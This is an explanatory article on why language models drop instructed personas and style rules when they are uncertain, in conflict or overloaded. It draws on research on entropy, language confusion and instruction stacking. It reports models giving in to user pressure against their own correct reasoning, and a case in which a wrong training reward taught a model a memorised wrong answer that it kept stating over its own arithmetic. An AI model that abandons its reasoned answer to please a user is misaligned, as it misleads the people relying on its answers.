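# Why instructed personas and style rules break down when a language model is uncertain or in conflict

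## What an instructed persona is and what uncertainty means inside a model

Companies that build products on large language models usually give the model written instructions about what character to take on and how to write, such as "be a patient tutor", "answer in French" or "never use bullet points". The model usually complies, but sometimes it slips after a few sentences. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko et al., 2024) describes a small example in which Cohere's Command R was answering a Chinese question in Chinese and wrote the English word "called" in the middle of the answer. The word was only the third most likely continuation, with a probability of 0.221.

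Command R had no explicit rule to follow there, only one implied by the language of the question. Explicit rules fail too. When the same researchers told twelve models in English to reply in another language (for example, "Respond in French"), the best model kept every line in the requested language 95.4% of the time, and the original Command R did so 68.1% of the time. Later models make this mistake less often, but they still make it.

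Why might persona and style instructions fail when a model is unsure of its answer, has too many demands to meet at once, or is drawn towards two outputs? The answer bears on how much of a model's apparent character comes from the instruction and how much from training.

### Where a model's character comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Software then picks one token, usually with some randomness, so a token with a probability of 0.221 will come up fairly often. The software adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Everything already written, including the model's own earlier sentences, can therefore affect the next choice.

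Developers make such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which enables it to continue a passage in almost any voice. Post-training then uses examples and feedback to make it a useful conversational partner. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes a common view that the pretrained model can play any of the characters latent in its data, and that post-training selects one of them, the Assistant. The paper also gives a reason to think that the Assistant becomes more than one character among many, since post-training typically adjusts only the Assistant's side of the conversation. A model's default assistant is the character it shows when nobody assigns it another. Its trained character consists of all the traits that training has put into its weights, whether or not they belong to that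 default.

An instructed persona is a character, role or voice that a model is told to adopt in its prompt, usually in the system prompt, which is the text a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Style rules, which are instructions about form such as tone, length, language or words to avoid, are often in the system prompt too. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a ranking in which the company that makes the model sets rules that nobody downstream can override, application developers add their own rules beneath those, and the user's requests come last. For example, if a system prompt forbids content about real public figures and a user asks for an essay on Taylor Swift, the model should refuse.

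That ranking comes from training. A system prompt is more text in the input, and it has authority only to the extent that post-training has taught the model to prioritize it. Researchers disagree about how well this works. Neumann and her co-authors reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, consists of tokens like any other text, and it becomes part of the input for the final answer.

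### Measuring uncertainty

Uncertainty, in what follows, means the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, p is the token's probability, and the result is in bits. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, each contributes ½ × 1, and the entropy is 1 bit. If 1,024 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. A split of 99 to 1 gives about 0.08 bits. (Some papers use natural logarithms and report nats; dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits.)

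A chat model is usually almost certain of the next token when it writes its own answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, had a median entropy of about 0.03 bits per token when writing its own replies and about 2.5 bits when reading ordinary web text without the chat format. Part of the gap comes from the format and part from who wrote the text. The model's entropy was also lower on its own replies than on other models' replies to the same questions, and slightly higher when the prompt assigned it a character such as a pirate.

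Entropy varies widely between steps, which the median doesn't show. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), Yeom, Sok and colleagues show that it is near zero at most steps and spikes sharply at a few, where the model commits to an answer or a direction. In *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small Llama model try several continuations wherever entropy was high and keep the one it assigned the highest probability. Its score on 200 mathematics problems rose from 41.5% to 47.1%, but it used about three times as many tokens.

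The stray English in Command R's answers is consistent with this. Marchisio et al. measured an average entropy of 1.228 at the points where the model slipped into English, compared with 0.356 elsewhere. The comparison is based on nine slips in fifteen answers.

### Not knowing, conflict and load

"The model was uncertain" can describe three different conditions, and only one of them reliably involves high entropy. We therefore can't conclude that instructions fail when entropy is high just because they fail when a model is uncertain.

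A model that does not know an answer spreads its probability over several different answers. Token entropy is a poor measure of this spread because one answer can be written in many ways. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model put 0.501 of its probability on that answer, divided among openings such as "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). The single token "Mos", which begins a different answer, had 0.312, so always choosing the most likely token produces "Mos". Across nine instruction-tuned models, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers came with at least 0.2 of the probability on a correct opening. This overcounts, because when the right answer is "Adam Smith", probability on "Adam" is included even if the model was going to write "Adam Levine". Even so, in up to a tenth of wrong answers, the model put at least 0.2 of its probability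 on the right answer but began a different one.

A cleaner test of not knowing is to ask the same question many times and calculate the entropy of the answers, as *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) does. If a four-option question is asked eight times, the entropy is 0 bits when all the replies match and 2 bits when each option gets two replies. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a right answer. *HACK* (2025) documents models that are highly certain of a wrong answer even though they can produce the correct one.

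Internal conflict is a different condition, in which two processes inside the model favour incompatible outputs. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for it in models' internal activations rather than their output probabilities. For example, they told models that the capital of France is New York and then asked what the capital was. As the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a second run that was completing the phrase "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the completion mentioned Paris or New York. They measured the strength of each answer by how often it appeared.

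In Google's Gemma-3 27B, the true answer led the false one by a median of 0.45 when the question stood alone. When the prompt added only a false claim, the true answer trailed by 0.35. When the prompt also told the model to trust its own knowledge over the user's, the two answers were nearly tied, at −0.01. Such a tie is a conflict only if both answers are strongly present, since two absent answers would also tie.

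Such a conflict can occur without raising the entropy of any token. Entropy describes a single step, given everything written so far, and different pulls can dominate at different steps. A model can assign nearly all its probability to each token in reasoning that favours Paris, and then do the same for each token in "Final answer: New York". The extreme case is answer thrashing, a loop in which a model repeatedly writes an output it has identified as wrong. Anthropic documented this in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

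*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) measures the milder kind. A small model, Qwen3-4B, had to infer a rule from worked examples. When the examples contradicted one another, its average entropy while reasoning rose from 0.14 to 0.17 bits. The higher figure is still low, equivalent to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 97.5% and 2.5%, though an average can hide a few large spikes.

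Conflict sometimes makes a model spread probability across more answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined versions of GPT2-XL, a small, old model, including one that had memorised contradictory facts about the same people. It measured the entropy of the model's provisional prediction at each layer. Entropy fell through the middle layers whether or not the facts conflicted. From layer 40, it kept falling towards 0 in the model with consistent facts but rose towards 1 in the model with contradictory ones. High entropy is therefore some evidence of conflict, but low entropy is only weak evidence that there is none.

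Finally, load means demands that compete with an instruction, such as a harder task, additional tasks or a long stretch of intervening text. It can occur even when the demands are compatible and the model has all the information it needs. Most prompts in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested load by combining up to twelve rules that one text could satisfy. A few hundred instead contained a deliberate conflict in the instructions themselves, such as a ban on the letter "e" together with an order to use the word "telephone". On satisfiable prompts with eight rules, fifteen models followed each rule about 41% of the time on average, but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports that models followed about 96% of instructions when given one, but with twenty, the rate was 60% for a Claude Sonnet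 model and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

### A toy calculation

Load, conflict and habit all affect the same next-token choice, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how an instruction that usually works can suddenly fail. Suppose the model can phrase a remark either in character or in its default voice, and let p be the probability of the in-character wording. The log-odds of that wording are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 when the two wordings are equally likely.

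Suppose the persona instruction adds 2 to the log-odds of in-character wording and default habit subtracts 1. The total is 1, so the probability of in-character wording is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Suppose the model then detects a mistake in its working. It has learned a stock phrase for this from training, such as "Wait, let me recheck that", in the default voice, and this subtracts another 3. The total falls to −2 and the probability to 12%. The instruction still adds 2, but it would have to add 5 to bring the probability back to 73%.

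In this example, the model becomes more certain of what to write as it leaves its character. When the probability of the in-character wording falls from 73% to 12%, the entropy of the choice between the two wordings falls from 0.84 bits to 0.53, so watching for a rise in entropy would not catch the change.

The numbers are made up, but the additive form has some support. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama model on personas such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. It induced them by putting examples of the persona's answers in the prompt and by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal activations. The effects of the two methods added up in log-odds, and the resulting S-shaped curve predicted the model's behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.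 On such a curve, the same added influence changes the probability most near the middle. One extra unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 98.2% only to 99.3%. The experiments used yes-or-no questions and no system-prompt personas, so applying the result to an instructed voice in running prose is an extrapolation.

A model's default habits can include a bias toward certain languages. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied points where Qwen3-8B had a wrong-language token among its candidates. That token was the most likely one in 56.74% of cases, so always choosing the most likely token would not have prevented the slip in those cases. A right-language token was in the top three 99.29% of the time. Part of the cause is that tokens from widely used languages tend to have larger output vectors, which raises their scores whatever the conversation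 is about. The paper adds that this cannot explain every mix-up, such as those between English and Chinese, where both languages have the advantage.

A longer answer gives a model more chances to slip out of character. Suppose an answer contains 200 independent choices of style and the model makes each one in character with probability 0.99. The chance that all 200 hold is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. At 0.999 per choice it is 82%. The assumption of independence is doubtful. Vasileva found that failures of different rules within one answer were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067, while *Instruction Stacking Collapse* found some pairs of compatible instructions that failed together far more often than their separate rates would predict. Neither study tested whether a model keeps up one voice over many sentences. In that case slips probably cluster, because each slip becomes part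 of the text the model continues from. At 0.99 per choice, more than 13% of answers would then stay fully in character, and the rest would contain more slips than independence predicts.

### What counts as a breakdown

Researchers who report that a model "broke character" may be counting different events. A broken style rule is the easiest to establish because a program can check for violations, such as a forbidden letter or a fourth paragraph when the prompt specified three. The result still depends on the scoring. Vasileva's checker fails a 48-word text when the rule requires 50, although it also records the near miss. Marchisio and her co-authors fail a whole response for one line in the wrong language, so the compliance rate, the share of responses that satisfy a given instruction, can fall simply because answers get longer.

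A change of register, such as a pirate persona starting to write like an encyclopaedia, breaks no rule that can be checked by counting, so a human or machine judge has to decide where it happened. A return to the default assistant is a more specific change, in which the text takes on the voice the model would have had with no persona. To show this, a study needs a sample of the default voice for comparison. Finally, a model may openly abandon the role, writing that it is an AI and will not continue. This can mean that the model is correctly following a different instruction, since a safety rule set by the model's maker is supposed to outrank a persona set by a developer.

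All four concern how the text sounds, but a persona can also fail in its decisions, which a test of voice alone would miss. *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the persona of an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor, had them buy, hold or sell a stock over 102 trading days, and scored only the trades. The personas changed how the models traded. But some personas that looked steady were mostly repeating one action with little regard to the market, and others traded differently from one run to the next.

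## When a model works out one answer and writes another

In answer thrashing, internal conflict and a change of voice appear in the same text. The model's orderly working becomes frantic as its attempts keep failing. Nobody had asked the models in the documented cases to play a character, so the voice they lost was the default assistant's composed one. An instructed persona might break down at the same point, but no published experiment seems to have tested that.

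### The triangle problem

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the fullest example, in excerpts from the model's reasoning about the area, S, of a triangle. The model reached the equation −½S = −12. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the model next wrote S = 48, with a tick beside it and a remark that this was interesting. It then redid the multiplication, got 24 and confirmed it, but wrote 48 cm² as its final answer.

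The remaining excerpts repeat the same pattern. The model wrote that it kept writing 48 by accident, then gave the answer as 48. It apologised for the confusion and gave 48 again, followed by "NO" and 24. It switched to capital letters. It wrote "I think a demon has possessed me" and proposed to accept 48 and move on, then withdrew the proposal as a joke and wrote 48 again. In the last excerpt, which is two tidy sentences, it multiplied by −2 to get 24, then gave the area, in a box, as 48 cm².

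After the first slip, the model got 24 whenever it did the arithmetic, and its errors came where it had to state the answer. This fits the idea that different influences can dominate at different steps. Almost the only plausible way to continue "(−12)(−2) =" is with 24, whereas the model can complete "the answer is" from its working or from memory.

By the last two sentences, the model had returned to its composed voice but not to the correct answer. Someone checking only the tone of those sentences would have found nothing wrong, so tone and correctness need separate checks.

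### Where the 48 came from

Anthropic traces the conflict to a mistake in its own training data. Developers often train models on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the result with a stored answer, and training makes the kind of text that received a high reward more likely. For this problem the stored answer was 48, which was wrong, so an attempt with correct working and a correct answer received a lower reward than one that ended in 48.

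Correct arithmetic can't produce 48, so the simplest way for the model to get the reward was to associate the problem directly with that number. Meanwhile, training on other problems, whose stored answers were correct, kept rewarding sound arithmetic. The model learned both habits, which lead to different answers on this problem.

Anthropic tested this account with an attribution graph, a map of the internal features that contributed to a particular output. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers can match to a recognisable concept. Anthropic traced the written "48" back to a feature it labels "say 48", which was already active while the model was reading the problem. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. For one token in the problem statement, the tool described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

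The timing is the best evidence that the 48 didn't come from a slip in the algebra, because something inside the model pointed to it before the algebra began. Still, this analysis covers one transcript, and Anthropic describes tracing the feature's influence but not the more direct test of suppressing the feature to see whether the model then writes 24.

Noticing the error doesn't end it, probably partly because noticing only produces more text. The problem statement stays in the input and keeps whatever influence it has. Every complaint about writing 48 also adds another 48 to the text, and language models tend to repeat what is already there.

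A loop can occur even when the model has a fair chance of writing the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each statement of the answer comes out as 48 with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of five wrong statements in a row is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the model will need five attempts on average to write 24. The loop and the outburst that comes with it depend on the model checking what it has written, because a model that never checked its work would stop after writing 48 once, with no outburst in its reasoning.

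### How rare thrashing is and what else sets it off

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model offered only to selected partners, reported the same behaviour. Thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. Those figures imply a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic does not explain the fall, but it says that signs of negative emotion in training transcripts sometimes helped it find and fix badly framed tasks. If those fixes included correcting wrong stored answers, there would have been fewer conflicts to set off a loop.

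Wrong answers turned out to be only part of the cause, however. Mythos Preview also thrashed over variable names in code, which led Anthropic to suggest that memorised sequences in general can cause this behaviour. Suppose a model has seen a certain line of code thousands of times, always followed by a variable named "index", and is now working on a program where the variable is "row". It can work out that "row" is correct and still write "index". No one rewarded a mistake in that case, because "index" was the right name in the code the model had seen before.

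This widens the range of situations in which thrashing could happen. Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and it expects thrashing to be negligible in real deployments of either model. That is easy to believe for wrong stored answers, since a user would have to bring the model the same problem or a very similar one. The argument is weaker for common code patterns, which users often bring to models, so Anthropic's expectation there depends mainly on how rare the behaviour was in training.

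Most loops also ended better than the triangle problem did. Mythos Preview usually recovered and put the correct output in the text meant for the user. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as a list with no items, which avoids the wrong answer but still fails the task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on emotional behaviour during training but no separate section on answer thrashing. This is unsurprising, since answer thrashing was already rare and becoming rarer, but it is weak evidence that the behaviour has stopped.

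### What happens to the voice

Anthropic had another model conduct and score about 2,400 test conversations with Opus 4.6, and found it mostly stable and composed, even when threatened with shutdown. Pressure alone therefore doesn't make it write in capital letters and talk about demons.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because those tests scored the model's behavior in conversations, while the thrashing occurred in reasoning text during training. Reasoning text can be livelier than a reply even when the model isn't thrashing. In another example from the same card, Opus 4.6 was evaluating an integral when its algebra reduced to I = I. It wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and then remarked that the symmetry was amazing. Measuring how far thrashing departs from the default voice would require a large sample of the same model's ordinary reasoning on problems of similar difficulty, which Anthropic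 does not present.

Anthropic also found features associated with emotion during thrashing. One, for panic and anxiety, was active in cases of thrashing and in about 0.5% of all reinforcement learning episodes. If the rate of thrashing for Opus 4.6 was around 0.03%, this feature was active roughly fifteen times as often as thrashing occurred. Anthropic notes that many of the other cases were long stretches of reasoning with no distress in the wording. A second feature, for embarrassed admissions of having mistyped or misspoken, was active in many thrashing transcripts. A third, for frustration, was active in some of them and in the integral example.

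Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's activations over 40 examples of thrashing and tracked how strongly they matched the model's representations of emotion concepts. "Stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong output, stayed high during the loop, and returned to normal once the model recovered. "Safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse.

The timing suggests that the outrage representation is not responding only to angry words such as "AAGGH" in the model's own output. The rise begins with the first wrong output, and the activations settle after recovery even though the angry words are still in the model's input. But an average over 40 examples can hide a lot of variation, and it cannot establish causation. The emotion-like activity might produce the change of voice, or the detected error might produce both. Researchers could test this by steering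 the model to keep its "calm" representation high and checking whether the loop continues in a level tone.

(Similar activity also builds up when a model fails at a task many times over, with no memorised output involved.)

In interviews before its release, Opus 4.6 described thrashing as a plausible source of negative experience, if it has experiences, because something outside its reasoning overrides what it has computed. This matches Anthropic's description but is poor evidence for it, because Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed, and a model's report on its own workings may be only a reasonable guess.

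### The seahorse emoji

A better-known loop involves the seahorse emoji, which does not exist. *Seahorse Benchmark*, an informal test of chatbots, credits a post on X of 6 September 2025 that showed ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, failing to work this out. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes an answer that switched between yes and no while producing horses, unicorns and various sea creatures. ChatGPT eventually reached the right conclusion and suggested a combination of other emoji.

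Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included a seahorse, and a formal proposal to add one failed in 2018. Many people remember one anyway. Their memory may have a real source, since Get Info's *Long time no sea* reports finding a seahorse among the built-in pictures of a 1988 Toshiba word processor. Models share the belief that the emoji exists. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Theia Vogel, an independent researcher who analysed the models' failure in 2025. Vogel suggests that models may have picked up the belief from people who hold it, or may have reached it independently because so many other sea animals have emoji.

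A false belief explains why a model answers yes, but explaining the loop requires looking at how the model chooses a token. Vogel used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate layers to see which token each would produce if the computation stopped there. According to Spicker's *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026), the late layers contained something like "seahorse" combined with "emoji". A model normally forms this kind of combination before writing an emoji. The combination for a horse, for example, leads to the horse emoji.

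The output layer then turns this internal state into a token. It scores every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the state by that token's stored vector, number by number, and adding up the results. The best match gets the highest score. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* includes Brian Huang's explanation that the state for "seahorse plus emoji" reaches this layer like any other, but has no matching token.

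A small example with invented numbers shows the result. Suppose the model represents everything with three numbers, for horse, sea and emoji, and its internal state is (1, 1, 2). The emoji number is higher because the sentence calls for an emoji. The horse emoji has the vector (1, 0, 1), so its score is 1×1 + 1×0 + 2×1 = 3. The probabilities in the table come from raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of those values.

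| Candidate | Vector | Score | Probability if a seahorse emoji existed | Probability without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 53% | – |
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 20% | 42% |
| Fish emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 20% | 42% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 7% | 16% |

Because probabilities must add up to 1, the share that would have gone to the seahorse passes to its neighbours. Nothing in the result records that the best match is missing. The entropy doesn't reveal it either. In this example it is 1.68 bits with a seahorse emoji and 1.47 bits without one, partly because there is one candidate fewer. (Real emoji often take several tokens, in which case the model goes wrong partway through a sequence, but the principle is the same.)

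The model then reads what it has written. The text now contains a claim that a seahorse emoji exists, followed by a horse, and a likely continuation is a correction. According to Spicker, the correction draws on what the model knows about the world, for instance that the picture shows a dolphin, rather than on any knowledge that the seahorse is missing from the vocabulary. The model therefore says it will give the real emoji and tries again. Sometimes each failure pushes it away from its last choice, and it runs through a long series of animals until it falls into a cycle or gives up.

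The seahorse loop and the triangle loop have different causes. Opus 4.6 could write 24 and did so several times, but a memorised answer kept overriding it. In the seahorse loop, the intended output doesn't exist, and no memorised answer competes with it. Both loops require a model that catches its own mistakes but misjudges what it would take to fix them.

It is less certain which models did this in 2025 than how they did it. Spicker says Vogel covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3, and that none of them identified the problem. *llms and the seahorse emoji* instead names GPT-5 and Claude. heise found that Claude did little better than ChatGPT, but that Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly. Those two also had information about Vogel's blog post, so they may have found the answer on the web.

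More recent models mostly answer correctly when asked whether the seahorse emoji exists. In an undated vote that Opper ran among six models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro all answered no. Only Kimi K2.5 answered yes, and it gave a false date for the emoji's approval. A model that has learned that the emoji doesn't exist has no reason to try to write it, so it never reaches the faulty output step. This bears on Spicker's claim that no amount of factual training data will cure the failure, because the fault lies in the output.

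Whether models get this right may depend on how the question is worded. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models chose between a message containing a seahorse emoji and one that declined to present it. All six chose to present the emoji, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonar Pro pointed out that it doesn't exist, and Kimi K2.5 supplied a squid. Neither vote tested for the loop, and all six models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. The evidence suggests that leading models of early 2026 had usually learned that the seahorse emoji doesn't exist, but it doesn't show that they would avoid a loop over another symbol that seems like it should exist but doesn't.

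### Loops as a fallback

Loops were a familiar fault long before either of these cases. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) treats repetition, degenerate text and invented facts as fallbacks that language models use when they are uncertain. It compared models within the same families and consistently found that smaller or less trained models tended to repeat themselves, while larger or more trained ones tended to invent plausible falsehoods. Within a single piece of writing, a model shifted in the opposite direction as its uncertainty grew, from invented facts to degenerate text and then to repetition. Adding randomness to the choice of tokens reduced repetition but produced more invented facts, which are harder to spot.

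Answer thrashing doesn't fit well among these responses to high uncertainty, even for a strong model. A model that repeats itself because it has nothing better to write produces the same phrase again and again. Opus 4.6 had an answer to the triangle problem, and each pass included new arithmetic or a correct statement of what had gone wrong. The seahorse loop is closer to the older pattern, since it begins with a plausible falsehood and can end in a cycle, but the model still comments accurately on each failure. Researchers would need to measure entropy during thrashing to determine how uncertain the model is, and Anthropic has not published such a measurement.

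### Right reasoning, wrong answer and no outburst

A model can also give an answer that contradicts its own reasoning. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked a model a question and then challenged its correct answer over eight rounds. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a particular wrong answer, but no new evidence. After each round, the researchers recorded which answer the model's reasoning supported and which answer the model gave.

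In one example, the question was where in the throat tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and the correct option was C. The user asked, "Are you sure?" In its reasoning, the model went through the options again and concluded that the answer was C, but its reply gave D.

Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, changed from a right answer to a wrong one on 12.0% of a set of general-knowledge questions. In 50.7% of those cases, its reasoning still supported the right answer when it first changed. That share was 50.0% on a harder set of questions with up to ten options, and 55.1% when the researchers removed the options and let the model answer in its own words. It was 32% on arithmetic problems, from only 25 cases. The researchers expected a lower share there because the answer to an arithmetic problem is usually the last line of the working, so the two have little chance to differ.

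Qwen3-32B lets users switch its reasoning mode off, so the researchers could compare the same model with and without reasoning. With reasoning off, the share of failures in which only the answer was wrong fell from 50.7% to 12.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what a model works out and what it answers. That is true of the share, but the model also gave way far more often with reasoning off, on 30.1% of questions. These figures imply that turning reasoning on raised failures in the answer alone from about 4% of questions to 6%, while failures without correct reasoning behind them fell from about 26% to 6%. Reasoning therefore increased the share mostly by preventing the second kind of failure, and only partly by making the first more common.

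More limited results from other models point the same way. GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes its reasoning in a separate channel, had the right answer in its reasoning in 9 of 17 first failures on the harder questions. Gemma-4-31B, which the researchers set up to reason in the body of its reply, had the right answer in its reasoning in 2 of 9. A separate channel may make it easier for a model to give an answer that differs from its reasoning, but these counts are too small to establish that.

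To check whether the software that judged the reasoning was finding conclusions that weren't there, Li and colleagues gave 100 of the mismatched cases to a second judge, GPT-4o. It read the same conclusion in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed in one. The mismatch is therefore real in most cases, but the reasoning was less clear than in cases where the model held firm, in which GPT-4o always found a conclusion.

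The researchers also checked the model's probabilities at the answer slot, the position just after the reasoning where the letter of the answer should appear. In 84% of the mismatched cases, the correct letter was the most likely one, with an average probability of 0.82. So the model usually still had the correct answer at the end of its reasoning, and the error arose between that point and the reply.

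The cause is harder to identify. A wrong letter can appear in only two ways: either the model wrote something else first and the probabilities changed before it reached the letter, or random sampling picked an unlikely option. Li and colleagues favour the first explanation. They found the errors concentrated in rounds where the user had proposed a specific wrong letter, and suggest that this letter regains influence as the model writes its reply. But they selected these cases because the answer was wrong, so the sample will also include errors caused by chance. If the correct letter has a probability of 0.82, sampling alone will produce a wrong letter 18% of the time. Running each case many times from the end of the reasoning would show how much of the mismatch is due to chance.

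Li and colleagues tried detecting the mismatch and having the model rewrite its answer to agree with its reasoning, but this made the results worse. On the general-knowledge questions, the rewrite corrected the answer in 13% of the cases where it was applied and made a correct answer wrong in 56%. After several rounds of pressure, the reasoning contains both the user's wrong answer and the right one, and the model often copied the wrong one into its rewrite.

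Here the answer competing with the reasoned one comes from the user, whereas in the triangle problem it came from memory. The tone is also different. In the tonsil example, the model gave its wrong answer in an ordinary, confident sentence, while the outbursts in the triangle and seahorse cases came after the model had read its own mistake and failed to correct it. A conflict between two outputs may therefore leave the model's tone composed as long as it doesn't detect its mistake. This is plausible, but Li and colleagues scored answers and not style, so one example can only suggest it.

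If that is right, developers checking whether an instructed persona will hold should look closely at the moments when the model corrects itself. Researchers could test this directly by deliberately training a wrong answer into a model, as Anthropic did by accident, then giving the model a persona and asking it the question. If a model told to be a pirate complained in a pirate's voice about writing 48, it would have kept the persona despite losing its composure. If it complained in the same words as Opus 4.6, the instruction would have failed when the model caught its mistake.

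## Style rules when the task gets harder

Answer thrashing is rare, but developers often give models several things to do at once. A company's system prompt may ask for short paragraphs and a fixed closing line, and then a customer asks a complicated tax question. Having to handle both may by itself make the model less likely to follow the style rules.

### Adding a second task

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) measured this effect using the psychological concept of prospective memory, which means remembering to carry out an intention later. Mittal started with 90 writing prompts, six for each of 15 types of rule that a program can check. One prompt asks for an article about conflict in sports teams, written entirely in capital letters. Mittal then appended an unrelated task: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, some arithmetic word problems or a news article to summarise.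 Three models answered more than 8,000 prompts across the experiments. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the rule.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
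| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| News summary | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Every added task lowered compliance in every model, though a trivia question lowered Llama's by only about one point. DeepSeek and Llama both followed the rules more often with three arithmetic problems than with one, so more work didn't always lower compliance further.

Part of that odd pattern probably comes from the sampling. Mittal drew 270 arithmetic problems per run, enough for 90 single problems, 30 sets of three and 18 sets of five. Over three runs, the five-problem figures rest on about 54 responses per model and a smaller selection of prompts, compared with 270 responses for the baseline. The significance tests compare each prompt with its own baseline, and their p-values imply somewhat different falls from those in the table. Llama's fall of 4.4 points with three problems is too small to produce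 the published p-value of 0.013, but a fall of about 8.9 points would. By that calculation, Llama declined steadily, losing 7.0 points with one problem, 8.9 with three and 18.5 with five. For o4-mini, the fall with five problems would be about 13 points instead of 19.5. DeepSeek's recovery at three problems remains unexplained.

Adding one arithmetic problem reduced compliance much more for some types of rule than for others. Compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 17 for the other two models. Llama lost 50 points on writing the whole response in JSON, a data format, and DeepSeek lost 44 on using an exact number of bullet points. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely fell, apart from an 11-point drop for DeepSeek on commas. These figures are rough because each comes from only 18 responses (six prompts, run three times),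 so a 50-point drop is nine responses.

Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every token, so the model can follow it constantly, while a closing phrase comes only after hundreds of tokens. But some of the failures have a simpler explanation. One prompt asked o4-mini for a rap about Alexander the Great, told it to finish the song with "Peace!" and add no words after that, and then appended a request to summarise a news article. o4-mini ended the rap with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, which counted as a failure. To pass, it would have had to put the summary before the song.

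Mittal read all 187 responses in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without that task. By Mittal's categories, 169 of them followed the rule in one part and broke it in another. Some of these are clear failures. DeepSeek, told to use no commas in its response, rewrote a sentence without any and then put two in the arithmetic. In others, such as the rap, it isn't obvious that the rule covered the second task.

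An instructed persona normally covers everything a model writes, so a lapse could not be justified that way. If personas behave like these rules, a likely point for a model to drop a pirate voice is the switch from conversation to calculation. However, Mittal tested no personas, and a voice may carry over from one task to the next more easily than a rule about bullet points.

### How much a reminder helps

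Mittal reports that adding a reminder restores compliance to between 90% and 100%. The revised prompt starts with the rule under the label "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", then gives the task, and ends with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. With five arithmetic problems, o4-mini's compliance was 92.6%, compared with 66.7% for the original prompt.

However, the new version also leaves out the writing task. The model does the arithmetic without writing the rap, so it has less to do and the rule can apply to only one thing. With a trivia question, responses averaged 248 tokens in this version and 558 in the original. Compliance was also higher than when models had only the writing task. The rule's prominence may explain some of that, but the prompts were also easier.

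In a separate, cleaner test, Mittal asked for a short text on a neutral topic, combined with up to five rules and up to three arithmetic problems, and tried each combination with and without a closing reminder. With the reminder, the share of responses that followed every rule rose from 77.0% to 82.8% for o4-mini, from 77.5% to 79.2% for DeepSeek and from 91.7% to 94.2% for Llama. Each model gave 120 responses with the reminder and 120 without, so these gains amount to about seven, two and three responses.

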